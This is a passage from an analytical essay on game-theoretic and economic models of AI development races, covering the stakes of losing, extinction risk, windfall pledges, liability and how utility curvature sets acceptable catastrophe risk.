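Such a player prefers catastrophe to the rival's safe win, so it would rather the rival cut corners, and might even sabotage the rival's safety work. Above *e* = 2, two such players each consider even a perfectly safe race with equal chances worse than certain catastrophe. They therefore prefer racing together to pausing together, and would gain nothing from a treaty. The earlier result that a joint pause always beats a joint race doesn't cover this case, because it assumed *W* of at most 1.

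In the 2013 model with public capabilities, raising *e* above 1 makes no further difference, because the leader can always take precaution equal to its lead and still win.

### When a laggard deploys an unsafe technology

Stafford and colleagues ask when a state uses a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. Their payoffs are 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster. Adding 1 to each gives the payoffs used here, so their "enmity", *e*, is the stakes ratio.

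Two states play a game over many periods. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with some chance of moving up a level each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or, from level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version causes a disaster with probability δ<sub>0</sub>, and deploying the weaker version causes one with a smaller probability δ<sub>1</sub>. Either attempt can also fail harmlessly, and the race then continues. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

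The laggard starts at level 1 and the leader at level 2. The laggard's capability is measured by *a*, the probability that an attempt with level-1 capability ends the race, by victory or disaster. Stafford and colleagues find that behaviour depends on the product *ea*, with a lower cut-off at 2δ<sub>1</sub> and an upper cut-off, called *T* here.

| Value of *ea* | What the laggard does | When the risk is higher |
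|---|---|---|
| Up to 2δ<sub>1</sub> | Waits until the technology is safe, as the leader does | No risk in either case |
| Between 2δ<sub>1</sub> and *T* | Waits unless it catches up | When the states are level |
| Above *T* | Deploys while still behind | When one state is ahead |

The published summary describes rivals as "moderately" or "highly" adversarial, which correspond in the model to the middle and bottom rows. Because the cut-offs apply to a product, the same hostility can count as moderate against a weak laggard and high against a capable one. The result applies to the lowest-risk equilibrium and holds when δ<sub>1</sub> is low, δ<sub>0</sub> is intermediate and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly.

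The lower cut-off comes from the case where two states are level. If both wait until the technology is safe, each loses half the time, for an expected loss of *e*/2. If one instead tries the weaker version now, it ends the race with probability *a*. This avoids an expected loss of *ae*/2 but adds a risk δ<sub>1</sub>, so trying is worthwhile when *ea* is above 2δ<sub>1</sub>.

The upper cut-off has no such simple formula, but when knowledge grows very slowly and the leader deploys its weaker version, the laggard's choice reduces to

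$$e\,(a-\delta_1)>\delta_0-\delta_1.$$

The left side is the value of denying the leader a chance to win, and the right side is how much riskier an attempt by the laggard is than one by the leader. In one example, Stafford and colleagues use δ<sub>0</sub> = 11% and δ<sub>1</sub> = 1%. With these values, if an attempt ends the race 12% of the time, the laggard deploys only when *e* is above 0.91. If it ends the race 14% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.77. With *W* = 1, deterring the laggard takes a severity above 0.10 in the 12% case and above 0.30 in the 14% case.

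In another example, with *e* = 0.3, *a* = 50% and δ<sub>1</sub> = 5%, this formula predicts that the laggard will deploy if δ<sub>0</sub> is below 18.5%. The limit Stafford and colleagues find is lower, about 17%, because knowledge grows quickly in their example and waiting gives the laggard a better chance of catching up.

The same example shows how safety research can backfire. Lowering δ<sub>0</sub> from 18% to 16% makes each attempt safer, but the laggard now deploys, and the leader switches to its most powerful version. The chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 9% to 17%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Reducing *e* cannot backfire this way in their model, because greater enmity never lowers the risk.

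A hostile laggard can become more dangerous as it grows more capable, but only up to a point. When it is far behind the leader, it has so little chance of winning that it waits. When it is closer, it gambles. If it draws level, it can achieve the same capability more safely. Stafford and colleagues suggest that outside countries could make a race safer by helping such a laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull away, though they think reducing the hostility may work better.

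### What the loser of an AI race would lose

People who put *W* near its maximum usually expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the argument, AI that can do most human work speeds up economic and technological progress, which leads to military superiority. An authoritarian winner could then abolish free elections and make its rule permanent.

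American officials and investors have described the stakes in similar terms. The 2025 US AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

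These statements are about *W*, and a high *W* doesn't imply a high *e*. Only a few of them compare defeat with catastrophe. One is from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which says the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance. But the firm may rank that risk first because it thinks it the most likely, so even this statement doesn't show that it thinks a Chinese victory would be worse than a catastrophe. Dario Amodei has argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing the technology first, but he still called for a slower pace in September 2026. Many of the speakers also have an interest in the outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has cited the race with China when arguing against rules on copyrighted training data.

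The main argument for a low *W* is that a decisive advantage may require a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progressing through numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, narrowly overtaking a rival gains very little. In most of the models above, by contrast, whoever finishes first takes the whole prize.

Large leads may also be hard to build and keep. Catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, partly because followers can train on the outputs of the leader's systems. Theft of a leading model would also be hard to prevent. Experts generally place AI companies at levels 2 to 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 can withstand a determined state. Earlier general-purpose technologies turned into military power slowly, and military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons,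 which a lead in software doesn't build.

However, AI systems that improve their own algorithms could quickly widen a small lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would also make it more likely that nobody stays in control. This is a good reason not to race, but it raises *q* without lowering *W*, since a winner that did keep control would still have its advantage.

Rendall and colleagues report a similar disagreement about nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quicker to shoot in a crisis. Similarly, a government's belief about *W*, right or wrong, determines whether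 it races.

The loser may also share in the gains. Roussel and colleagues include such spill-overs in *W*, along with hostility between the players and how quickly a win becomes a military advantage. Cheaper medicine or better software could reach a country that did not invent it, but would count for little if the country had lost its independence.

The dispute affects the thresholds a great deal. Suppose the loser gives up the whole prize (*W* = 1) if the winner's advantage is decisive and a fifth of it (*W* = 0.2) if not. If a player thinks a decisive advantage is 90% likely, its average *W* is 0.92, and a joint pause is an equilibrium when *C* is at least 1.04. At 50%, the threshold falls to *C* = 0.33, and at 10%, a joint pause is an equilibrium at any severity. Since nobody has measured these probabilities, two governments could read the same safety research and reach opposite conclusions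 about pausing.

Some strategists want to prevent *W* from being realised. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this would last, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large, visible data centres unnecessary. If projects become well defended against cyberattacks, the threat would also come to depend on missiles. Deterrence would then reduce the chance of losing to a rival but add a risk of nuclear war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know which effect is larger.

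### Promises to share the gains

How much the windfall clause introduced earlier lowers *e* depends on how much the firms value the donations. Bova and colleagues measure this with a "donation enmity", written *d* here. It is 0 if a firm values a donation as much as keeping the money and 1 if it regards the donation as no better than disaster. If the winner donates a share *t*, the stakes ratio becomes

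$$e'=e\,\frac{1-t}{1-td}.$$

In the running example, let *e* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.3. A pledge of 14% lowers the stakes ratio to 0.45, at which a joint pause becomes an equilibrium. With a pledge above 72%, a joint pause is the only equilibrium. Both players would gain from signing a 72% pledge. On a scale where catastrophe is 0 and a safe win without a pledge is 1, each player expects 0.71 from pledging and pausing, compared with 0.64 from racing without a pledge.

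Bova and colleagues test whether firms would sign a full pledge in the 2013 model, with two firms, μ = 2, *e* = 0.5 and capabilities that become public after signing. Without a pledge, the chance of disaster is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. A full pledge removes the risk because nobody gains by winning, and each firm's expected payoff is then 1 − *d*. Firms are therefore better off signing if *d* is below about 0.42.

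The more dangerous the race, the more firms can dislike the donations and still sign. At μ = 1 the limit rises to 0.56, which is above *e*, so firms would sign even if they liked the donations less than a rival's victory. With five firms and μ = 2, the limit is 0.67.

A clause can also be adopted late, when everyone already knows who is ahead. The leader then gains from some clause as long as *d* is no higher than 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the precaution it would take without one. If the leader is 0.2 ahead at *e* = 0.5, *s* is 0.4 and the limit on *d* is 0.71. At *d* = 0.3, a pledge of 68% is enough for the leader to take full precaution. The leader's expected payoff doubles from 0.40 to 0.80, and the laggard's rises from 0.20 to 0.64. A leader far enough ahead to take full precaution without a clause gains nothing by signing one.

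Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up its prize alone. They acknowledge that a winner could become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. This problem is worst when *W* is high because the winner's advantage is decisive. Those are also the cases where lowering *W* would help most. The model also assumes that the prize can be divided. Profits can be divided, but a share of the conqueror's income would do little to reassure a state that fears conquest. Tan's prize-sharing remedy has the same limitation.

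### One player willing to wait and one that is not

Rivals may disagree about how bad defeat would be. The table shows the equilibria for different pairs of *e* values in the running example, where a player with *e* above 0.45 always races and one with *e* below 0.176 always pauses.

| Player A | Player B | Equilibrium | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.3 | Both race | 15% |
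| *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.1 | A races, B pauses | 11% |
| *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.3 | Both race or both pause | 15% or 0% |
| *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.1 | Both pause | 0% |

In the first row, B is willing to pause but races because A does. Lowering B's stakes ratio to 0.1 makes B more cautious, but it reduces the danger by only about 4 percentage points and lets A win more often. Lowering A's ratio to 0.3 makes a joint pause possible, and makes it certain if B's ratio is already 0.1. Efforts to reduce the fear of defeat therefore help most when they focus on the player that fears it most.

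A small benefit may also be enough to persuade that player. With *e* = 0.5, racing against a careful rival is only 0.0125 better than pausing, on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and a safe win is 1. Any benefit that is worth more than that to A, and that A gets only by pausing, makes a joint pause an equilibrium with a B at 0.1. At *e* = 1, the benefit would have to be worth 0.1375, eleven times as much.

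A country's behaviour doesn't show directly which kind of player it is. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Chinese leaders may care less about losing, or they may doubt that the technology is close. Their view of *W* can also change. If racing makes an opponent more likely to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, statements that the winner will take everything may have a similar effect, because they shape what the other side expects if it loses.

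## Extinction and losses without limit

The stakes ratio *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*) falls towards 0 if the winner's advantage disappears. It also does so if *W* stays the same and the severity *C* grows without limit, as it might for a player that considers human extinction incomparably worse than defeat. (Figures in this section without a named source are own calculations.)

At *e* = 0, a player's expected utility is the probability that the race ends safely, whoever wins. In the running example, pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both players to pause. When *W* = 1, this is already the only equilibrium at any severity above 4.67.

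The argument works only if a pause lowers the total risk. Pausing while a rival keeps racing doesn't lower the total risk if both racers share a hidden flaw or if the least careful player determines the risk.

### When fear of extinction is a reason to race

Pausing can even raise the total risk. Suppose a player's system would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time if the player raced and won, and its rival's system would do so 50% of the time. A cautious player's system carries no risk, and a player that races alone wins 75% of the time. The table gives the total chance of catastrophe.

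| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player pauses** | 0% | 37.5% |
| **Player races** | 7.5% | 30% |

If both race, each wins half the time, and the risk of catastrophe is the average of 10% and 50%, or 30%. If the player stands aside, the rival wins 75% of the time and half of those wins end in catastrophe, a risk of 37.5%. A player who fears only extinction therefore races against a racing rival, and increasing *C* does not change that choice.

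In general, racing lowers the total risk when the player's own risk is less than 2*p* − 1 times its rival's, where *p* is a lone racer's chance of winning. At *p* = 0.75, the player has to be less than half as dangerous as its rival. At *p* = 0.6, it has to be less than a fifth as dangerous, because pausing adds less to the rival's chance of winning.

This is the motive behind Tan's saviour premium. A rival that agreed with the 50% estimate would race against this player only if it preferred catastrophe to defeat, so the rival probably thinks its own system is safer than that. Suppose both players fear only extinction, and each puts its own risk at 10% and the other's at 50%. The table above then shows the game as each player sees it, a stag hunt in which each should pause only if it is at least 50% sure that the other will. So two players who care only about human survival can still end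 up racing. If both systems in fact carry a 50% risk, so does the race, although each player expected 30%.

Shulman and Thornley give a general reason to distrust such estimates in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. Other things being equal, the actors who most underestimate the dangers of deployment are the most likely to deploy, which is a form of winner's curse.

The reversal also depends on only the winner's system being able to cause a catastrophe. If each racer can cause one whether or not it wins, standing aside leaves a 50% risk and joining the race raises it to 55%.

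The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped write the 2013 race model, also warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a pause could backfire by shifting work to less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states. He views a pause more favorably if a developer uses its lead to take extra precautions and still stays ahead of its rivals. But he estimates that current leads are a few months.

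### Every risky action scores the same

If we treat extinction as infinitely bad instead of taking a limit, every action with any chance of catastrophe is worth minus infinity on the original payoff scale. The 30% and 37.5% options above get the same score, and so does a one-in-a-trillion risk. No option is free of risk, so even a world that gave up on advanced AI would score minus infinity. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years, which are 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war.

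One fix is to rank actions by their chance of catastrophe and use the prize only to break ties. Setting *e* to 0 in the rescaled payoffs does this. The ranking is sensible when the choice is between a 30% and a 37.5% chance of catastrophe, but it would also have a player accept certain defeat to remove a risk of one in a billion billion.

A milder version of the same problem arises when *C* is finite but has no upper limit. In the running example with *W* = 1, the unilateral threshold is 1/*q* − 2, where *q* is the risk from a racing winner. That is 4.67 at a 15% risk, 98 at 1%, and just under a billion at one in a billion. However small the risk, caution is the only equilibrium if *C* is large enough.

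### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in the economics of climate change. The worst disasters are the least likely, but their probability may not fall fast enough to keep the expected loss finite. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster of severity 10, and each disaster ten times worse is a fifth as likely. The first adds 0.1 to the expected loss, the next 0.2 and the next 0.4, so the total grows without limit. If each were a twentieth as likely instead, they would add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, for a total of 0.2. The expected loss therefore depends on how quickly probability falls among the most severe disasters, and there is almost no evidence about that.

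Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that limited evidence gives the distribution of outcomes a fat tail, meaning that probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially. Suppose consumption growth over the next two centuries follows a bell curve. If the width of the curve is known, the value today of one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption is finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and averaging over the possible widths gives a curve whose tail falls only as a power of the distance from the centre. The value of an extra unit rises exponentially as growth becomes more negative, which is faster than the probability falls, so its expected value is infinite. More data thins the tail, but no finite amount thins it enough to make the expected value finite.

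Weitzman applied this to warming. He assumed a 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and part of his point was that nobody could make much better ones.

Weitzman avoided concluding that society should pay an infinite price by putting a limit on the loss. The limit is similar to the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. His version measures how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk that civilisation ends. He thought this number was presumably very big, and the rest of his analysis depends on it. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular way he had modelled them.

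The economist William Nordhaus showed how much the infinite result depends on its assumptions in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). In his simplified version, γ is relative risk aversion near zero consumption, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Expected utility is finite if γ is below *k* + 2, so it is finite at γ = 2.5 and *k* = 1.5 but not at γ = 3.5 and *k* = 1. A fat tail alone therefore does not make expected utility infinite. Weitzman uses the value of an extra unit of consumption, for which the limit is *k* + 1. Nordhaus's first example lies exactly on that limit, where the value is already infinite, although he describes it as finite.

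Nordhaus also objects to how much society would have to spend if losses could be infinite. With the utility function Weitzman uses, and γ above 1, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a hit is one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, since societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when removing them would also be ruinous.

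His most useful point for a race is that the theorem contains no policies. If no one can stop the worst asteroids, they make no difference to what anyone should do, however bad they are. A fat tail of terrible outcomes gives a player a reason for caution only to the extent that the player's own caution makes those outcomes less likely, as with the severity *D* in Tan's model.

Nordhaus also looked at historical collapses in consumption and found that their tail was too thin to produce the infinite result. This is weak evidence about extinction, because economic records can only include disasters that people survived.

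Putting a limit on the loss makes *C* finite but leaves its value unknown. This uncertainty matters less in the running example than in climate policy, because once a player is confident that *C* is above 4.67, it makes no difference whether the true value is ten or ten million. The exact value matters only when the chance of catastrophe, or a player's influence on it, is very small.

### Fanaticism about small probabilities

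In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a good or bad enough outcome outweighs any ordinary certainty. Bostrom's paper *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) gives the best-known example. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises to repay Pascal many times over if he hands over his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until, by Pascal's own arithmetic, even a minute chance of getting it makes handing over the wallet worthwhile.

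In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas start from a certain benefit and repeatedly swap it for a slightly less likely but vastly larger one. Each swap looks like an improvement, yet the last gamble is almost certain to yield nothing. Anyone who rejects that last gamble must either hold that at some step a tiny loss of probability outweighs any gain in value, however large, or give up the principle that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for accepting the gamble because the alternatives are worse.

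Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that people may treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In a race, this rule can fail when small risks add up. Suppose developers ignore any risk below one in a million, and ten thousand deployments each carry a one-in-two-million risk of catastrophe. The developers would ignore the risk from every deployment, even though the total risk is about 0.5%.

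Another answer is to put an upper limit on *C*. A player with a limit of 1,000 and *W* = 1 would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe to avoid certain defeat, even if the catastrophe were a million times larger than one that reaches the limit. This avoids the mugger, but beyond some point the player doesn't mind how many more people die.

None of this is needed to justify caution at the 5% to 31% risks in the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite. Fanaticism becomes relevant when a player can change the total risk only slightly. For example, if one small developer among many would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million by pausing, it has a strong reason to stop only if *C* is enormous.

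### Whose loss counts

Even if a catastrophe would end the human species, *C* may not be large for the player that risks it, because firms, leaders and states lose different things.

A firm that cares only about money can lose no more than its future profits, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Extinction is no worse for it than bankruptcy, so *C* = 0 and *e* = *W*. But extinction would also kill the people who run the firm, and *C* is higher if they take that into account at work.

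A leader who thinks only of their own life has more to lose, but also something to gain. Bostrom considers what would be best for people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that safe superintelligence would cure ageing, raising that to about 1,400. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below 97%. This is the simplest of his models, and the figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If people valued each future year 3% less than the one before, the 97% limit would fall to 44%.

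Bostrom's assumptions make the standstill value *N* low. If a safe win is worth 1 and death now is worth 0, forty more years without the technology are worth about 0.03, or 0.56 with the 3% discount. For Katzke and Futerman's states, which care only about survival, *N* is 1. The rival's medicine would presumably extend the life of Bostrom's leader too, so *e* could be close to 0. That leader would have no reason to race just to win, but would accept a large risk to break a permanent halt. The leader might still accept a temporary pause to make the technology safer.

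Bostrom also works out how long to wait when safety research steadily lowers the risk. Waiting reduces the chance that the launch kills everyone, but some people die in the meantime. His formula gives a level of risk at which the launch should go ahead:

$$P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate now, *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a safe launch and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. The table compares three decision-makers when safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The third is indifferent to the timing of deaths as long as humanity survives, and while waiting faces only the risks Ord estimates from pandemics and nuclear war.

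| Who decides | Launches once the risk is below |
|---|---|
| Leader with 15 years left to live | 38% |
| Average person, with 40 years left | 19% |
| Planner who cares only about humanity's survival | 0.3% |

If the risk is 15% today, the leader and the average person would launch at once, while the planner would wait about 37 years. All three treat the launch as an extinction risk, but they choose differently because each person is nearly certain to die of other causes, which are unlikely to wipe out the species. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity. It adds that sharing safety techniques with them may not always reduce existential risk, since making a system safer may make them willing to launch it.

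Bostrom says that his models do not on their own support any policy, but he suggests developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65, so an older person can fear for their own life and still want the race to slow down.

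Shulman and Thornley use standard government cost-benefit analysis, counting American lives saved, to work out what the United States should spend on preventing catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they estimate that an average American has about a 1% risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade. They propose a set of measures, including safety research and better detection of new pathogens, that would cost less than $400 billion and, they argue, cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point. A cut of that size would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, and with heavy discounting for the ten-year delay, the benefit would be $646 billion. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans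 alive today.

The measures' benefits therefore exceed their costs even without counting benefits to foreigners or future generations. The weakest part of the argument is the assumed risk reduction of a tenth of a percentage point, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a cautious estimate but cannot measure. They think half a point is more realistic.

A state might assess a race using the same $7 million per life, which values the lives of 330 million Americans at about $2.3 quadrillion. In the running example, racing against a racing rival is worthwhile only if *e* is above 0.176, so a rival's victory would have to cost the United States more than $400 trillion. That is over 13 years of its current national output, or the equivalent of 58 million American deaths. This probably understates the case for caution, because the $7 million comes from people's choices about very small risks, and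 few people would accept a 15% chance of death at the same rate. The calculation doesn't apply to a government that thinks its citizens would lose their freedom or their lives if it were defeated.

*C* includes the loss of future generations only if the player cares about them. Take a player with *W* = 1 and *C* = 9, and suppose that counting future people makes the loss a thousand times larger. Its *e* falls from 0.1 to about 0.0001, so it would accept certain defeat rather than a 1-in-5,000 chance of extinction. Shulman and Thornley call the equivalent result for governments an overshoot. A state that put overwhelming weight on future people would impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny reductions in risk, and they argue that it would lose most voters' support.

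They propose that governments count future people only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think would be enough to fund extensive refuges from which survivors could rebuild. Citizens' attitudes to extinction may also shift. In a survey they cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they described a future much better than the present.

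### Why liability fails after extinction

The law usually makes a firm take account of other people's losses by letting victims sue. After extinction no victim is left to sue and no firm is left to pay, so a legal penalty for causing it adds nothing to what the firm already expects to lose. This is why Tan wants developers to post collateral in advance.

Liability can still work for disasters that people survive. In the running example, a firm might care only about profit and get nothing if its rival won. Against a careful rival, such a firm would race unless it expected to pay damages of at least 1.22 times the prize whenever its own system caused a disaster. If only one disaster in ten left the courts working, the damages would have to be 12.2 times the prize. If none did, no amount would be enough. A firm also can't pay more than it owns, and in a disaster its prize is already gone.

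*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability can still be a deterrent when a disaster could be existential. Tan's reasoning is that survivable and existential disasters come from the same failure to control the system, and that a leader cannot tell beforehand which one it would cause. Fear of paying for a survivable disaster would then make both kinds less likely. This holds while survivable disasters are a large share of the total, but the damages needed for deterrence grow as that share shrinks.

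A fee that the firm pays before it races doesn't have this weakness. In the same example, a fee of about 14% of the prize would be enough to make the firm pause against a careful rival, whatever share of disasters people would survive.

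## How the curve of utility changes the prize

An unlimited loss pushes the stakes ratio *e* towards 0. An unlimited prize can push it towards 1, because next to a prize of endless value, losing to a rival looks about as bad as catastrophe. Advanced AI might offer such a prize, since some models of economic growth end in a singularity, a point at which consumption becomes infinite. Whether endless wealth has endless value depends on how fast an extra dollar loses its worth as people get richer. (Figures in this section without a named source are own calculations.)

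### A ceiling on the value of wealth

If relative risk aversion is γ, as in Nordhaus's argument about fat tails, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to *c*<sup>−γ</sup>, where *c* is consumption. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ = 1, a quarter as much if γ = 2 and an eighth as much if γ = 3. The utility of living for a year at consumption *c* is then

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\quad(\gamma\neq1),\qquad u(c)=\bar u+\log c\quad(\gamma=1).$$

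When present consumption is set to 1 and the utility of death to 0, the constant ū measures how much better it is to be alive than dead.

If γ = 2, utility is ū − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Becoming ten times richer removes nine tenths of the 1/*c*, and infinite wealth removes only the remaining tenth, so utility never exceeds ū. Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. At γ = 1 (log utility) it has none, and every tenfold rise in consumption adds 2.3, however rich a person already is.

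The height of the ceiling depends on the value of a year of life, *v*, measured in years of present consumption. If people would give up six years' worth of consumption for one more year of life, *v* is 6. Utility at present consumption, *u*(1), equals *v*, so the ceiling is *v* + 1/(γ − 1).

Now offer someone unlimited consumption with a probability δ of death. Refusing is worth *v*, and accepting is worth (1 − δ) times the ceiling. The two are equal at

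$$\delta^*=\frac{1}{1+v(\gamma-1)},$$

which is the largest risk of death worth taking for unlimited wealth. With *v* = 6 it is 14% at γ = 2 and 8% at γ = 3. With log utility any risk short of certain death is acceptable. The table gives the largest acceptable risk for smaller prizes too.

| Prize, as a multiple of present consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
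| 10 | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

At γ = 2, the first doubling of wealth provides half the value of unlimited wealth. When γ is closer to 1, utility still has a ceiling, but it can be too high to restrain anyone. The largest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth is 25% at γ = 1.5 and 63% at γ = 1.1.

### Jones's growth models

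Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when a society should stop using a technology that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a constant yearly risk of extinction, and the society chooses how many years to run it. Another year is worth the risk as long as *v*, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, is below the growth rate divided by the risk. *v* rises as people get richer, because their lives are better and extra consumption matters less to them.

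With a 1% yearly risk, the society should run the AI until *v* reaches 10. Starting from *v* = 6, log utility requires consumption to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, consumption needs to grow only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and brings a 4% chance. With γ = 3, Jones finds that the required growth takes 2.4 years and brings a 2% chance.

At a 2% yearly risk, the society should never start, whatever γ is, because a year of life is worth more than the growth. With log utility, the best run drops abruptly as the risk rises, from 40 years at 1% a year to under seven years at 1.5% and zero above 1.67%. Jones calls both of his risk figures "completely made up", so the useful result is how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

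His other model replaces the yearly risk with a single one that the society faces on adopting the technology. It also lets the economy grow at 2% a year without AI. The largest acceptable risk for an immediate singularity is then 7.1% at γ = 2 and 2.6% at γ = 3, well below the 14% and 8% above. Jones's formula is the one derived earlier multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{(\gamma-1)\,g_0}{r}},$$

where *g*<sub>0</sub> is growth without AI, 2% here, and *r* is the rate at which the future loses weight, also 2% (half from discounting and half from deaths). The factor is one half at γ = 2 and one third at γ = 3. People who turn the gamble down get much richer anyway, and most of what wealth can do for them comes from the early gains. If AI raises growth to 10% without a singularity, the acceptable risks fall only a little further, to 4.9% and 1.9%.

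Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the simpler model by adding growth without AI and pauses that make the technology safer. According to an August 2025 update, the original code missed some cases in which a pause is best.

The estimate of *v* matters almost as much as γ. Jones gets 6 by dividing the value of a year of life, about $250,000, by consumption per person, about $40,000. A later paper of his, discussed below, uses the same $10 million for a life but puts consumption at $56,000. Dividing the $10 million evenly over 40 remaining years then gives a *v* of about 4.5, which raises the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth at γ = 2 from 14% to 18%. But people care less about distant years, and if they discount the future at 3% a year, the same $10 million implies a *v* of 7.7 and an acceptable risk of 11%.

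All these estimates come from how people trade money against small risks at ordinary incomes. Nobody has observed how much someone with a hundred times today's consumption values another dollar, so the ceiling is an extrapolation.

### Longer lives

An AI that accelerated growth might also cure diseases. Jones supposes that it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable extinction risk from a singularity then rises from 7.1% to 30% at γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 27% at γ = 3. Longer life and extinction risk are measured in the same units, so diminishing returns to wealth do not shrink this gain. With Jones's discounting, the longer life is worth a third more than the shorter one at the same consumption, which is enough on its own to justify a 25% risk.

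Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones gives later years much more weight, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls to 3.1% if AI does nothing for life expectancy, and rises to 91% if it halves the death rate. The 91% figure depends partly on his assumption of a constant birth rate, which means that a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster forever. But in his simpler example, where a fixed number of people are born each year, a society that didn't discount the future at all would still accept a 50% risk to double lifespans.

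Bostrom's cut-off of 97% came from life expectancy alone, but he also allows for a better quality of life, and his formula puts no ceiling on that improvement. If AI added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, the acceptable risk would be 33%, and making each year twice as good would raise it to 67%. If the improvement came only from consumption and γ were 2, unlimited wealth would make life at most a sixth better, and the acceptable risk would be 43%. To justify 67%, AI would have to improve lives through things that people can't buy more of now, such as freedom from pain or old age.

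### Spending to make AI safer

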